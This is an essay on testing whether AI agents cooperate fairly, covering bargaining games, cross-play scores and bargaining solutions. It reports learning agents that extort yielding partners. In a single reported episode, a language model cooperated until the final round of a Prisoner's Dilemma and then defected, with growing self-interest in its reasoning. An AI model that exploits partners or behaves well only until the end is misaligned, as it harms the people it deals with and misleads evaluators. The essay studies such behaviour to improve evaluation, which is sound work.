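# Does fitting in with new partners show that an AI agent cooperates fairly?

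## Matching a partner and dividing a gain

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, treats cooperation as more than one problem. Two drivers approaching each other on an unmarked road need to follow the same rule, but neither minds whether both keep left or both keep right. Two friends choosing a concert also need to make the same choice, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each would rather hear the other's favorite together than their own favorite alone. Whichever concert they attend together, one of them will enjoy it more, so they have to divide a gain as well as match.

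AI agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, can face either problem. Researchers often test these agents by pairing them with partners they have never met, and treat a high average payoff as evidence of good cooperation. That is about right for an agent in the drivers' position, but an agent in the friends' position can earn a high payoff while behaving in quite an unfriendly way.

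### Three small games

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sets out three games that cover both cases and a harder one. Two players each choose B or S (for Bach and Stravinsky) at the same time. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| | Pure coordination | Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
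|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose S | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| They choose differently | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium (or stable) if neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. In all three games, both players choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing S, because a player who switches alone drops to 0. An outcome is Pareto-optimal (or efficient) if nobody can get more without somebody else getting less. Every match in the table is also Pareto-optimal. Stability and efficiency, the two properties game theorists usually look for first, therefore rule out the mismatches but don't determine which match to pick.

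In a pure coordination game this doesn't matter, because the players gain by matching and don't care which match they reach. The two Bach or Stravinsky games are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They are also bargaining problems, meaning games with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently.

A game can have mixed motives without being a bargaining problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Only one outcome would count as cooperation. Stastny and colleagues point out that research on cooperation among learning agents had mostly used games of this type, where two developers can guess what a cooperative agent should do without speaking to each other. An agent's success in these games is weak evidence of how it will do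 in games with several rival ways to cooperate.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of what the drivers need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), his 1969 definition counts a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention if everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and everyone wants the last person to follow it provided the rest do. There must also have been another regularity that would have had the same support if people had followed it instead. All this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

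Lewis also required the members of the group to have roughly the same preferences about every combination of actions. That describes the drivers well but the friends rather badly. Work on AI agents tends to use "convention" more loosely, to mean a pattern of behaviour that each member follows because the others do, when a different pattern would also have worked. In this looser sense, "we always go to the Bach" can be a convention even though it favours one friend.

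Once the drivers match, each gets 1, the most either could get under any arrangement, so they have no reason to disagree. The game requires only convention compatibility, which is an agent's ability to arrive at the same convention as a partner it has not trained with.

### A shared coin, and where it stops helping

The friends in the symmetric game could try to be even-handed by each choosing at random. Besides the two matches, the game has one equilibrium, in which the first player picks B three times in five and the second picks B two times in five. They then meet only 48% of the time and average 1.2 each. These averages are equal, but both are lower than the 2 a player gets by giving in.

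The friends do much better if they share a coin toss. Both go to the Bach on heads and the Stravinsky on tails, so they always meet, and each gets 2.5 on average. Neither wants to back out after seeing the result, because the friend who lost the toss gets 2 by going along and 0 by going to the other hall alone. Game theorists, following Robert Aumann, call this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives traffic lights as an everyday example, since drivers at a junction match their actions to a signal they can all see.

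The usual way to judge whether the coin is fair as well as convenient is with a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by combining the players' payoffs. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the two players' payoffs leaves the ranking unchanged. In the symmetric game, swapping the payoffs from the Bach concert gives the payoffs from the Stravinsky concert, so an impartial function ranks the two equally. Stastny and colleagues conclude that all impartial welfare functions recommend the fair coin, which is slightly too strong. The plain sum of payoffs is 5 with or without the coin, so someone who cares only about the sum permits the coin but doesn't insist on it. Still, nobody impartial has an objection to the coin, and anyone who puts some weight on equality will want it.

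The solution depends on both players seeing the same toss and being willing to abide by it. Agents without a shared signal may have to take turns over repeated meetings instead.

In the asymmetric game, the coin toss no longer stands out from the other plans. Always going to the Bach gives the two players 4 and 1, always going to the Stravinsky gives them 2 and 2, and tossing a fair coin between the concerts gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. The table below compares these plans under three familiar impartial principles, with the best value in each column in bold.

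| Plan | Average payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Always S | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |

A utilitarian, who maximises the sum of the players' gains, picks B. An egalitarian, who looks after the worse-off player, picks S. Someone following the mathematician John Nash's rule picks the coin, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree (here 0 each).

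Loading the coin doesn't settle which division is fair, because the best probability depends on the rule used to choose it. If the coin lands on B with probability p, the players average 2 + 2p and 2 − p. A utilitarian maximizes the sum, 4 + p, and so wants p = 1. An egalitarian maximizes the smaller payoff, 2 − p, and so wants p = 0. A third rule maximizes the product, (2 + 2p)(2 − p), which gives p = ½. Each of these rules is a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one division from all the feasible ones, and each has serious defenders.

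Impartiality can still rule out some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues describe a more extreme game whose two efficient equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but it is hard to defend, because swapping the players gives (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10). A formula that treats the players alike and ranks more for both above less for both must therefore select (15, 10). The same test doesn't settle the asymmetric game, because swapping (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is neither better for both players than (2, 2) nor worse for both.

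So two reasonable people can agree to be impartial in this game and still want different outcomes. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They worry that two companies might each train a negotiating agent on a defensible idea of fairness without consulting each other. If one agent holds out for B and the other for S, both get 0.

### Testing agents with strangers

Many AI agents learn by self-play, which means playing repeatedly against copies of themselves or agents that are learning alongside them. The term also refers to a test in which those training partners play each other. In a cross-play test, agents from separate training runs play each other instead.

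Suppose a laboratory runs the pure coordination game many times, and half the runs settle on B and half on S. Every agent gets a perfect score of 1 in self-play. When the laboratory pairs agents from different runs at random, they match about half the time, so the average score falls to about 0.5. It falls because some of the paired agents learned different conventions, as British and French drivers do, and not because any agent became less competent.

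Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the standard use of this comparison. A small gap between the self-play and cross-play averages means that agents coordinate about as well with strangers as with training partners, while a large gap means they rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions from training. The goal is called zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a new partner at first meeting, with no further training. The score gives limited information even for this purpose. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, remark that a drop when partners change shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game the players used it.

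In the setting that Wolski and colleagues study, all the agents share a single reward, so no agent can do well at its partner's expense. If we rerun the imaginary laboratory on the asymmetric game, with half the runs settling on B and half on S, self-play averages 3 for the first player and 1.5 for the second. Cross-play averages about 1.5 and 0.75. The scores halve, as they did in pure coordination, but here each mismatch is also a clash over who gets how much. We therefore can't tell from the size of the drop whether the agents misunderstood each other or were in conflict over the split.

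A tester can also go beyond cross-play among agents of one design by adding held-out partners, agents that the tester keeps out of training and introduces only at test time. These partners form the background population, and the agents being scored form the tested population. Melting Pot, a suite of test games for groups of agents, works this way. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes some tests in which most of the group uses the strategy being examined, and others in which a single agent uses it among unfamiliar partners.

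### Three readings of a high score

When an agent earns a high payoff with held-out partners in a bargaining problem, there are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have been compatible with its partners because it guessed their convention and followed it. It may have a fair disposition and look for divisions its partners have good reason to accept. Or it may be good at taking from partners who yield.

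Littman and Stone (2001) already showed the last possibility in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*. They had simple programs play chicken, a game named after two drivers who speed toward each other until one swerves. If both swerve, each scores 3. If only one swerves, that one scores 1.5 and the other scores 3.5. If neither does, each scores 1. One of their strategies, Bully, never swerves. Its partners were programs that learn by trial and error what scores highest against the behaviour they face, and the best reply to Bully is to swerve.

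Bully ranked first in the experiment by its own payoff, averaging about 3.37 a round. The payoffs imply that its partners averaged a little under 1.5. Godfather, a strategy that offers mutual swerving and punishes partners who refuse it, scored between 2.85 and 2.95 against the same learners.

Bully's score depends on its partners. Two Bullies get 1 each. If a fraction y of its partners always swerve and the rest never do, Bully averages 1 + 2.5y. When more than four in five partners swerve, that average exceeds the 3 that two swerving drivers each get. Bully's rank in a test therefore depends partly on which partners the tester chose.

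Bully's stubbornness exploits its partner when their interests conflict, but helps them both when their interests coincide. Littman and Stone also ran Bully in a game where both players do best at the same outcome, worth 3 each, but can get stuck at a poorer one worth 1 each. Pairs of learners often got stuck and averaged between 1.4 and 1.9. Bully held to the better choice until the learner joined it, which raised Bully's average to 2.85 and benefited the learner too.

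This matters for newer methods that train agents to lead. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) observe in *ConventionPlay* that an agent trained only with inflexible partners learns to defer to whatever convention it meets, even a poor one. Their method trains agents to probe what a partner can do and then steer it toward the best convention it can follow. They define compatibility by joint payoff alone, which is reasonable in their tasks because all agents receive the same reward. But in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, no convention is best for both players, and an agent with the same steering ability could use it to get its own way every time.

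Learning agents have done something similar. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a 2026 paper, reports that agents learned to extort a partner that adapted to them within each game but received no further training. When two of these extorters played each other and both kept learning, their attempts to extort each other pushed them toward cooperation. This again suggests that the extortion had worked largely because the partner was ready to yield.

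The weakness of yielding is exploitability, which is how far a partner can raise its own payoff at an agent's expense by playing against that agent's habits. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, shows why exploitability arises in bargaining problems but not in pure coordination. In its setup, each player announces which options it will accept, and the pair then plays one at random from those both accept. If they have no acceptable option in common, both fall back on defaults that clash, and they get nothing.

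In pure coordination, accepting either option is never worse than insisting on one, whatever the partner does. In the asymmetric game, the options are principles, one favouring B and the other favouring S. Two flexible players average 3 and 1.5. If only the first player insists on B, the payoffs become 4 and 1, so the flexible partner loses 0.5. If only the second insists on S, both get 2. If both insist, coordination breaks down and both get 0. Flexibility therefore protects an agent from breakdown, but it also gives others an incentive to take advantage of it.

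### Fair outcomes and fair dispositions

An agent can easily reach a fair division of payoffs in one case without having a fair disposition, and vice versa. Its disposition concerns what it would do if things were different, in particular if the roles, the payoffs or the partner's firmness changed.

Suppose an agent is the second player in the asymmetric game and its partner chooses S. If the agent also chooses S, they get 2 each. This equal split looks fair whether the agent is egalitarian or just wants its own best outcome, which for the second player is S. It would look equally fair if the agent chose S out of habit in every game that offers it, or copied whatever its partner seemed set on.

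Changing the game separates these. Move the agent to the first seat, and the self-interested one switches to B, where it now gets 4, while the egalitarian stays with S and gives up 2 by doing so. Raise the payoffs for both choosing B from (4, 1) to (4, 3), and the egalitarian moves to B, because the worse-off player now does better there; the creature of habit stays put. Bring in a partner who insists on B round after round, and the copier gives in at once. (An egalitarian might give in eventually, since 1 is better than 0. How long it holds out is itself informative.)

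An impartial agent can also look greedy, as when it chooses B from the first seat and collects 4. If it also chooses B from the second seat, where B earns it only 1, it is maximising the sum of the payoffs and is as impartial as the egalitarian.

None of this shows up in an average payoff unless the tester varies these conditions and reports the results separately. Even a long record of good behaviour can depend on a condition that nobody has changed yet. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of language models in mixed-motive games, includes a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players knew when the game would end. One model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored 95 out of 100 for cooperative behaviour in the first three rounds, 93 in the next six and 12 in the last. A tester who looked only at the model's moves and stopped after round nine would have seen almost no sign of the change. There was some warning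 in the model's reasoning and messages. Between the first three rounds and the next six, the score for self-interest in its reasoning rose from 34 to 63, and the score for strength of commitment in its messages fell from 79 to 55. The paper presents this as a case study of a single episode, which is weak evidence of how common such changes are.

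## Bargaining solutions as yardsticks for fair outcomes

A tester needs a standard to judge whether one division is fairer than another. Bargaining theory offers several, and three of them lead to different answers in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. Each comes with axioms, which are explicit conditions a rule must meet, so we can see what a person accepts by adopting it. We can also tell which disagreements are about fairness and which result from the choice of units for the payoffs.

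### Possible deals and the cost of no deal

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) set up the model that most later work uses. Each agreement two people could reach gives them a pair of payoffs, which can be plotted as a point on a graph, and all these points together form the feasible set. One of them, the disagreement point, is what the two get if they fail to agree. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) notes that either player can bring about disagreement alone, while any other point needs both players' consent.

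Nash measured payoffs in utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. These numbers have no natural zero or unit. If we double all of one person's utilities, or add 5 to each, they still describe the same choices. Nash used this freedom to set both players' disagreement payoffs to 0.

He also let the players agree on lotteries, which makes the feasible set convex. For example, if (4, 1) and (2, 2) are feasible, so is every point on the straight line between them. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the feasible set of the asymmetric game is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 2). The efficient deals lie on the edge from (2, 2) to (4, 1).

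### Four rules and what each gives up

Nash asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the deal is Pareto-optimal.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same with the players swapped, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of one player's utility doesn't change which deal the rule selects.
- Contraction independence: if the rule selects a deal from a large set, and some of the other deals become unavailable, it still selects that deal. (Economists usually call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

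Only one rule meets all four conditions. Among the deals that leave nobody below the disagreement point, it selects the deal with the largest product of gains, (x − d₁)(y − d₂), where x and y are the payoffs and d₁ and d₂ the disagreement payoffs.

To prove this, we choose units so that the deal with the largest product of payoffs is (1, 1). No feasible deal can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. We can therefore enclose the feasible set in a larger set that is symmetric between the players and whose only efficient deal with equal payoffs is (1, 1). The rule must select (1, 1) from the larger set by efficiency and symmetry, so it must also select (1, 1) from the original set by contraction independence.

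In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter small possessions. At the solution, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept his ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, which is a larger total but a smaller product, 56. Giving up the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter. The product rule favours such a concession whenever the proportional gain on one side outweighs the proportional loss on the other.

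Critics attack contraction independence more than any other condition. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) gives the usual complaint, that removing options can shift the balance of power between the players and that the axiom keeps the outcome from responding. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a different set of four axioms, which replaces contraction independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a player shouldn't end up with less when new deals become available and the other player's best possible payoff stays the same. The resulting rule uses each player's ideal payoff, which is the most that player could get from any deal the other would accept over disagreement. It selects the efficient deal at which both players get the same fraction of the way from disagreement to their ideals.

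Suppose the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.7, 0.6) and (0, 1). Nash's rule selects (0.7, 0.6). Now add the deal (0.5, 1) and all lotteries between it and the old deals. Every old deal remains and each player's ideal payoff is still 1, but Nash's rule now selects (0.5, 1). The first player loses 0.2 because the pair has more options. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both players' payoffs rise from 0.64 to 0.67.

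That rule has the opposite fault. If we remove from the larger set every deal that gives the first player more than two thirds, the deal the rule selected is still available. But the first player's ideal has dropped, so the rule now gives that player 0.57 and the other 0.86. The first player loses out because deals they were never going to get have disappeared, whereas Nash's rule still selects the same deal as before. The loss may be justified if we think of the missing deals as bargaining chips, but an arbitrator comparing the merits of the remaining deals could reasonably ignore them.

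The egalitarian rule, which Kıbrıs credits to Kalai's work of 1977, maximises the smaller of the two gains. In most problems this means equal gains, as large as possible. The attraction is strong monotonicity: nobody ever loses when the feasible set grows, whatever happens to anyone's ideal payoff. The price is scale invariance, because a rule can only equalise gains if one player's unit is comparable with the other's. (In some problems the rule also guarantees only weak efficiency, so it may miss a change that helps one player at no cost to the other.)

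In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known defence of the utilitarian rule based on how people rank gambles. It replaced an older approach, which he conceded critics had discredited, in which an observer measures everyone's utility by intuition and adds up the results. Harsanyi showed that if each person and society rank gambles consistently, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so using a plain sum still requires somebody to decide that people's utility scales are comparable.

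The sum also leaves out the disagreement point. If the second player could get 1.2 without agreeing, the utilitarian rule would still select (4, 1), and that player would reject the deal.

| Rule | Selects the deal with | Main conditions it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | the largest product of gains | individual monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | equal fractions of the ideal gains | contraction independence |
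| Egalitarian | the largest smaller gain | scale invariance |
| Utilitarian | the largest sum | scale invariance, monotonicity, and the guarantee that nobody falls below the disagreement point |

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces this split to two views of what utilities are. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules fit the view that utilities are numbers with no meaning beyond the choices they describe. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules rely on the assumption that utilities measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, says that people may compare utilities for efficiency, to find the largest total, or for equity, to share that total. The utilitarian rule compares them for efficiency and the egalitarian rule for equity.

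### Changing one player's units

In the asymmetric game, the ideal payoffs are 4 and 2. A fair coin gives the players 3 and 1.5, which are three quarters of their ideal payoffs, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, like Nash's, is the coin. The next table shows what happens if the designer multiplies all the second player's rewards by a constant.

| Second player's rewards | Both B; both S | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky |
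|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | (4, 1); (2, 2) | always B | always S | fair coin |
| Doubled | (4, 2); (2, 4) | indifferent | fair coin | fair coin |
| Quadrupled | (4, 4); (2, 8) | always S | always B | fair coin |

Each player's preferences are the same in all three rows, so a self-interested second player's best reply to any given strategy is also the same. Yet the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions switch which player they favor between the first row and the last.

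The middle row also shows why the coin is so stable. With the second player's rewards doubled, the game is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry are enough to select the coin. Any rule that is also scale-invariant must then select it in the other two rows. The normative disagreement that Stastny and colleagues found in this game therefore depends on what the rewards mean. If they only encode what each agent would choose, the game is the symmetric one in different units, and the coin is as natural a choice as it was there. The disagreement over whether to seek the largest total or an equal split arises only if one unit of reward to the first player is worth the same as one unit to the second.

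We might be able to investigate how one human player's rewards compare with another's, but for artificial agents a designer usually sets the exchange rate. Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best for it, so two benchmarks that differ only in this scaling could reach opposite results about which agents are fair. Anyone using a benchmark that reports the total reward, or the reward of the worst-off player, therefore needs a reason to think that the players' units are comparable. There is a decent reason if all the players do the same job and every coin counts as one point, whoever picks it up. If one player grows crops and another guards them, the designer has largely invented the exchange rate between their rewards.

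This kind of trouble also arises outside toy games. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats groups in a population as bargainers over a single predictive model that has to serve all of them. In census data from North Dakota, age helped roughly ten times as much in predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. A method that minimised the largest absolute shortfall from a group's own best model gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over a crude baseline. It gave white workers −74%, meaning that it predicted their incomes less well than the baseline did. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gave each group 57%. North Dakota is an extreme case, but the two groups had roughly equal room for improvement in only 27% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor studied.

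Scale invariance has a drawback too, because it discards information when the units are meaningful. Suppose two people with equal needs can divide an hour of a doctor's time. The full hour would spare the first person 100 days of pain or the second person 1 day, and part of the hour would give a proportional benefit. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both split the hour in half. A utilitarian would give it all to the first person, and an egalitarian would give nearly all of it to the second. I suspect most people would want to know how many days of pain each person could be spared before dividing the hour.

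### Where Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky part

The two scale-free rules can give different outcomes. Suppose two players divide a pie. The first player's payoff is its share, x, and the second's is the square root of the remainder, √(1 − x). If they don't agree, both get 0. Kıbrıs works through this case as a negotiation over tariffs between the European Union and a country that wants to join.

Nash's rule maximises x√(1 − x), which gives x = 0.667. Each player's ideal payoff is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets x = √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618. The egalitarian rule gives the same result here because the ideal payoffs are equal. The utilitarian rule gives the first player 0.75.

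None of the four splits the pie in half. The second player's square-root utility means that player dislikes risk, valuing half the pie for certain at 0.71 but an even chance of the whole pie at only 0.5. Under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, a player does better when the opponent is more averse to risk. That makes sense as a prediction, since a cautious negotiator has more to fear from a breakdown, but it is harder to defend as a principle of fairness.

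Nash's rule also gives negotiators a reason to misrepresent their attitude to risk. In Kıbrıs's example, a cautious negotiator who pretends to be indifferent to risk gets a half instead of a third. This makes the rule a questionable yardstick for testers who want to distinguish fairness from firmness, because it favours whoever seems less afraid that the negotiation will fail.

*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart the rules can get when both players' ideal payoffs are set to 1. The greatest distance between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions is 0.372. It occurs in the larger of the two sets used earlier, where Nash selects (0.5, 1) and Kalai-Smorodinsky selects (0.67, 0.67). The utilitarian solution can be 0.707 from either. This happens when one available deal gives the first player everything and the second almost nothing,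 for a total barely above 1. The utilitarian rule selects that deal, while the other two select deals close to an even split.

### Alternating offers

Nash's axioms describe an agreement but not the haggling that leads to it. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which Kıbrıs also surveys, represents that haggling as a series of offers. One player proposes a division of a pie, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they swap roles and try again, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay reduces the value of any deal, multiplying it by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

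Suppose a proposer expects to get a share v of the pie. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round, and v in the next round is worth δv now. The proposer therefore offers δv and keeps the rest, so v = 1 − δv, which gives v = 1/(1 + δ). The proposer gets two thirds of the pie if δ is 0.5 and 53% if δ is 0.9, and the advantage of going first disappears as δ approaches 1.

Rubinstein proved that the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans in which the players make only threats they would want to carry out. In it, the responder accepts the first offer. The same calculation works for the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game if the players offer lotteries. With δ at 0.9, they get 3.16 and 1.42 if the first player makes the first offer, and 2.84 and 1.58 if the second does. Both pairs approach the Nash solution, (3, 1.5), as δ approaches 1. Binmore, Rubinstein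 and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that this convergence is general.

The result gives Nash's rule a second foundation that doesn't depend on fairness. The players in Rubinstein's model care only about their own payoffs, and they split the pie evenly because they are equally patient. If the opening player's discount factor is 0.99 and the other's is 0.98, the opener gets 67% of the pie. Theorists describe such cases with a weighted Nash product, in which exponents on the two gains represent bargaining power. Nash described his symmetry condition as expressing "equality of bargaining skill". So two agents that reach the Nash solution may both be fair, or they may be self-interested and equally patient.

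### Turning a solution into a score

The simplest score divides the product of gains that a pair of agents achieves by the largest feasible product, which is 4.5 in the asymmetric game. Always going to the Bach and always going to the Stravinsky both score 89%, so the score doesn't distinguish between opposite ends of the efficient range. The separately trained agents that averaged 1.5 and 0.75 by mismatching half the time got half of what the coin would give, but they score only 25%, because halving both gains quarters their product. Taking the square root of the ratio raises their score to 50%, but it still gives the same score to always going to the Bach and always going to the Stravinsky.

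Another option is to measure how far a pair's payoffs are from the solution point, but this can give a better score to a pair whose players are both worse off. Suppose one pair always meets at the Bach concert, for payoffs of 4 and 1, while another meets there three times in four and otherwise fails to meet, for 3 and 0.75. The first pair's distance from the solution point of (3, 1.5) is 1.12, and the second pair's is only 0.75. If we double the second player's rewards, the order flips, to 1.41 against 1.5, because distance depends on reward scales even when the solution does not.

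The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule suggests a third score, which is the smaller of the two players' gains, each measured as a fraction of that player's ideal gain. The coin scores 75%, either concert alone scores 50%, and the mismatching agents score 37.5%. Han and colleagues use this measure and call it relative improvement. A practical advantage is that a tester can publish both fractions, so readers can see which player did worse.

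Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) use such a yardstick in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* to score their system, which proposes divisions for two parties. They report a "Nash efficiency" of 99.45% on artificial problems, 54.24% on human negotiations over camping supplies, and 88.67% on human negotiations over books, hats and balls. They left out the human negotiations that ended without a deal, which is reasonable for a system that only suggests divisions but would be a serious mistake in a test of negotiating agents. An agent that made half its negotiations fail and tossed a fair coin in the rest would score 100% on the deals it reached, but 25% once the failures were counted.

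The order of scoring and averaging also matters. If half the pairs in a test always go to the Bach concert and half always go to the Stravinsky concert, their average payoffs are (3, 1.5), which is a perfect score. Scoring each pair first and then averaging the scores gives 89%. Only the second method distinguishes these pairs from pairs that take turns.

Each of these scores also needs a disagreement point. In the asymmetric game, a mismatch gives both players 0, but suppose the second player has a fallback worth 1. Nash's rule then moves from the fair coin to always S, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to a lottery that lands on B one time in three. In a longer game, failing to agree might mean that each player works alone or that they punish each other, and the designer's choice between these affects which outcome counts as fair. If both players end up below the disagreement point,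 their two negative gains multiply to a positive product, so a score that doesn't exclude this case rewards mutual harm.

The set of possible payoffs can be nonconvex when players have no shared lottery and meet only once. The asymmetric game then has just two efficient deals, (4, 1) and (2, 2). They tie under both scale-free rules because they have the same Nash product and the same smaller fraction of a player's maximum gain. Theorists have extended some rules to nonconvex cases, and *n-Person Nonconvex Bargaining* does so for a family that includes the egalitarian rule.

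Han and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Alvin Roth that, with more than two players, no rule can satisfy all four of the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms. For example, if two players divide one pie and a third can have a separate pie, equal fractions would give everyone half a pie and waste the other half of the third player's. The usual fix is to make the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which lets the third player have all of its own pie. This method requires a weaker form of the monotonicity axiom.

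Kıbrıs notes that each of these rules gives the same solution to any two negotiations with the same feasible set of payoffs and the same disagreement point, even if they differ in other ways. One player may have done all the work that produced the gain, or may need the food more. The score will reflect such differences only if the payoffs do.

### Does the choice of rule assume the answer?

One objection is that scoring agents by the Nash product requires the tester to assume that the Nash solution is fair, so an agent that follows another defensible principle loses marks for disagreeing with the tester. This objection is correct in the asymmetric game when payoffs are taken at face value. A utilitarian agent scores 89% when paired with its copy, as does an egalitarian agent, even though neither violates its own principle.

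Han and colleagues accept a version of this point. They suggest that people decide which axioms matter in their setting and let the axioms determine the rule. This makes the choice easier to argue about, but somebody still has to make it. A more ambitious idea is to let the players bargain over the rule. Kıbrıs describes a 1986 model by Eric van Damme in which each player names a bargaining rule. If the two rules conflict, the feasible set shrinks so that neither player can get more than its own rule gave it, and the players apply both rules again. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both to name Nash's. This shows which rule is in the players' interest to name, but not whether that rule is fair.

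Bargaining rules can all exclude an outcome even when they disagree about the best one. In the earlier game with equilibria of (15, 10) and (1, 11), suppose the players can also use lotteries and get (0, 0) if they disagree. The utilitarian and Nash rules select (15, 10) for certain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it a probability of 91%, and the egalitarian rule gives it two thirds. None of the four selects (1, 11) for certain, so none of them supports an agent playing second that insists on 11 every time.

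Even this reply depends partly on units. If the second player's payoffs are multiplied by 15, the equilibria become (15, 150) and (1, 165), and the utilitarian rule selects the second because its sum is larger, 166 against 165. If they are divided by 11 instead, the equilibria become (15, 0.91) and (1, 1), and the egalitarian rule selects the second. Neither change affects what the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules select. The case against the stubborn agent is therefore firm if the rewards are comparable as written, or if the tester relies only on the scale-free rules.

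How much a tester can rule out as unfair varies considerably between games. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules pick opposite ends of the efficient edge, so the four rules together rule out little except mismatches. In the symmetric version, all four accept a fair coin flip between the two matched outcomes. An agent that gets 3 with every partner in that version, and leaves each of them 2, is much harder to defend as fair.

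## Theory on whether fairness is itself a convention

The rules of bargaining theory give different answers about who should get what, yet people divide rent, tips and housework every day without using any of them. A tradition in philosophy and economics going back to David Hume explains this by custom. In its strongest form, the view is that fairness is mostly a matter of following the local convention. If that is right, someone who fits in smoothly with strangers has already shown most of what fairness requires.

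### The case for custom

Two bargainers may both prefer any of a hundred deals to no deal, but each will concede only as far as it expects the other to hold out, and the other is reasoning in the same way. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them, ends this guessing. It could be a round number, a river on a map or last year's price. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) gives the 50-50 split as a prominent example. A focal point can work without being just, as long as both sides notice it and expect each other to notice it.

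Precedent is a focal point that grows stronger with use. In Lewis's account, people repeat what worked last time because they expect everyone else to repeat it. Hume had already described two men who row a boat in time without promising each other anything, and he thought that respect for property arose in the same way. Later writers dropped Lewis's requirement that people have roughly similar preferences. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) defines a convention as any equilibrium that everyone expects in a situation with several equilibria. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf treats conventions as correlated equilibria, like the friends' shared coin, so his account also covers cases where interests conflict.

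Conventions in this wider sense govern much of economic life. Young lists landowners' and tenants' shares of a crop, lawyers' percentages in malpractice cases and estate agents' commissions. These figures can stay the same for years while the conditions that might once have justified them change, and similar communities that rarely deal with each other can settle on different ones. A lawyer seems fair when charging the usual percentage and greedy when charging double, though nobody could derive either percentage from a theory of justice.

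In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), Robert Sugden considers why anyone *ought* to follow a convention. Once nearly everybody follows one, people plan around it, and whoever breaks it harms others who were only doing the normal thing. The people harmed resent it, and most of us dislike being resented. Sugden argues that people come to regard a rule as binding when almost everyone follows it and each follower is better off if the people they deal with follow it too. A rule can meet both conditions without treating people equally or benefiting society as a whole, and Sugden accepts this.

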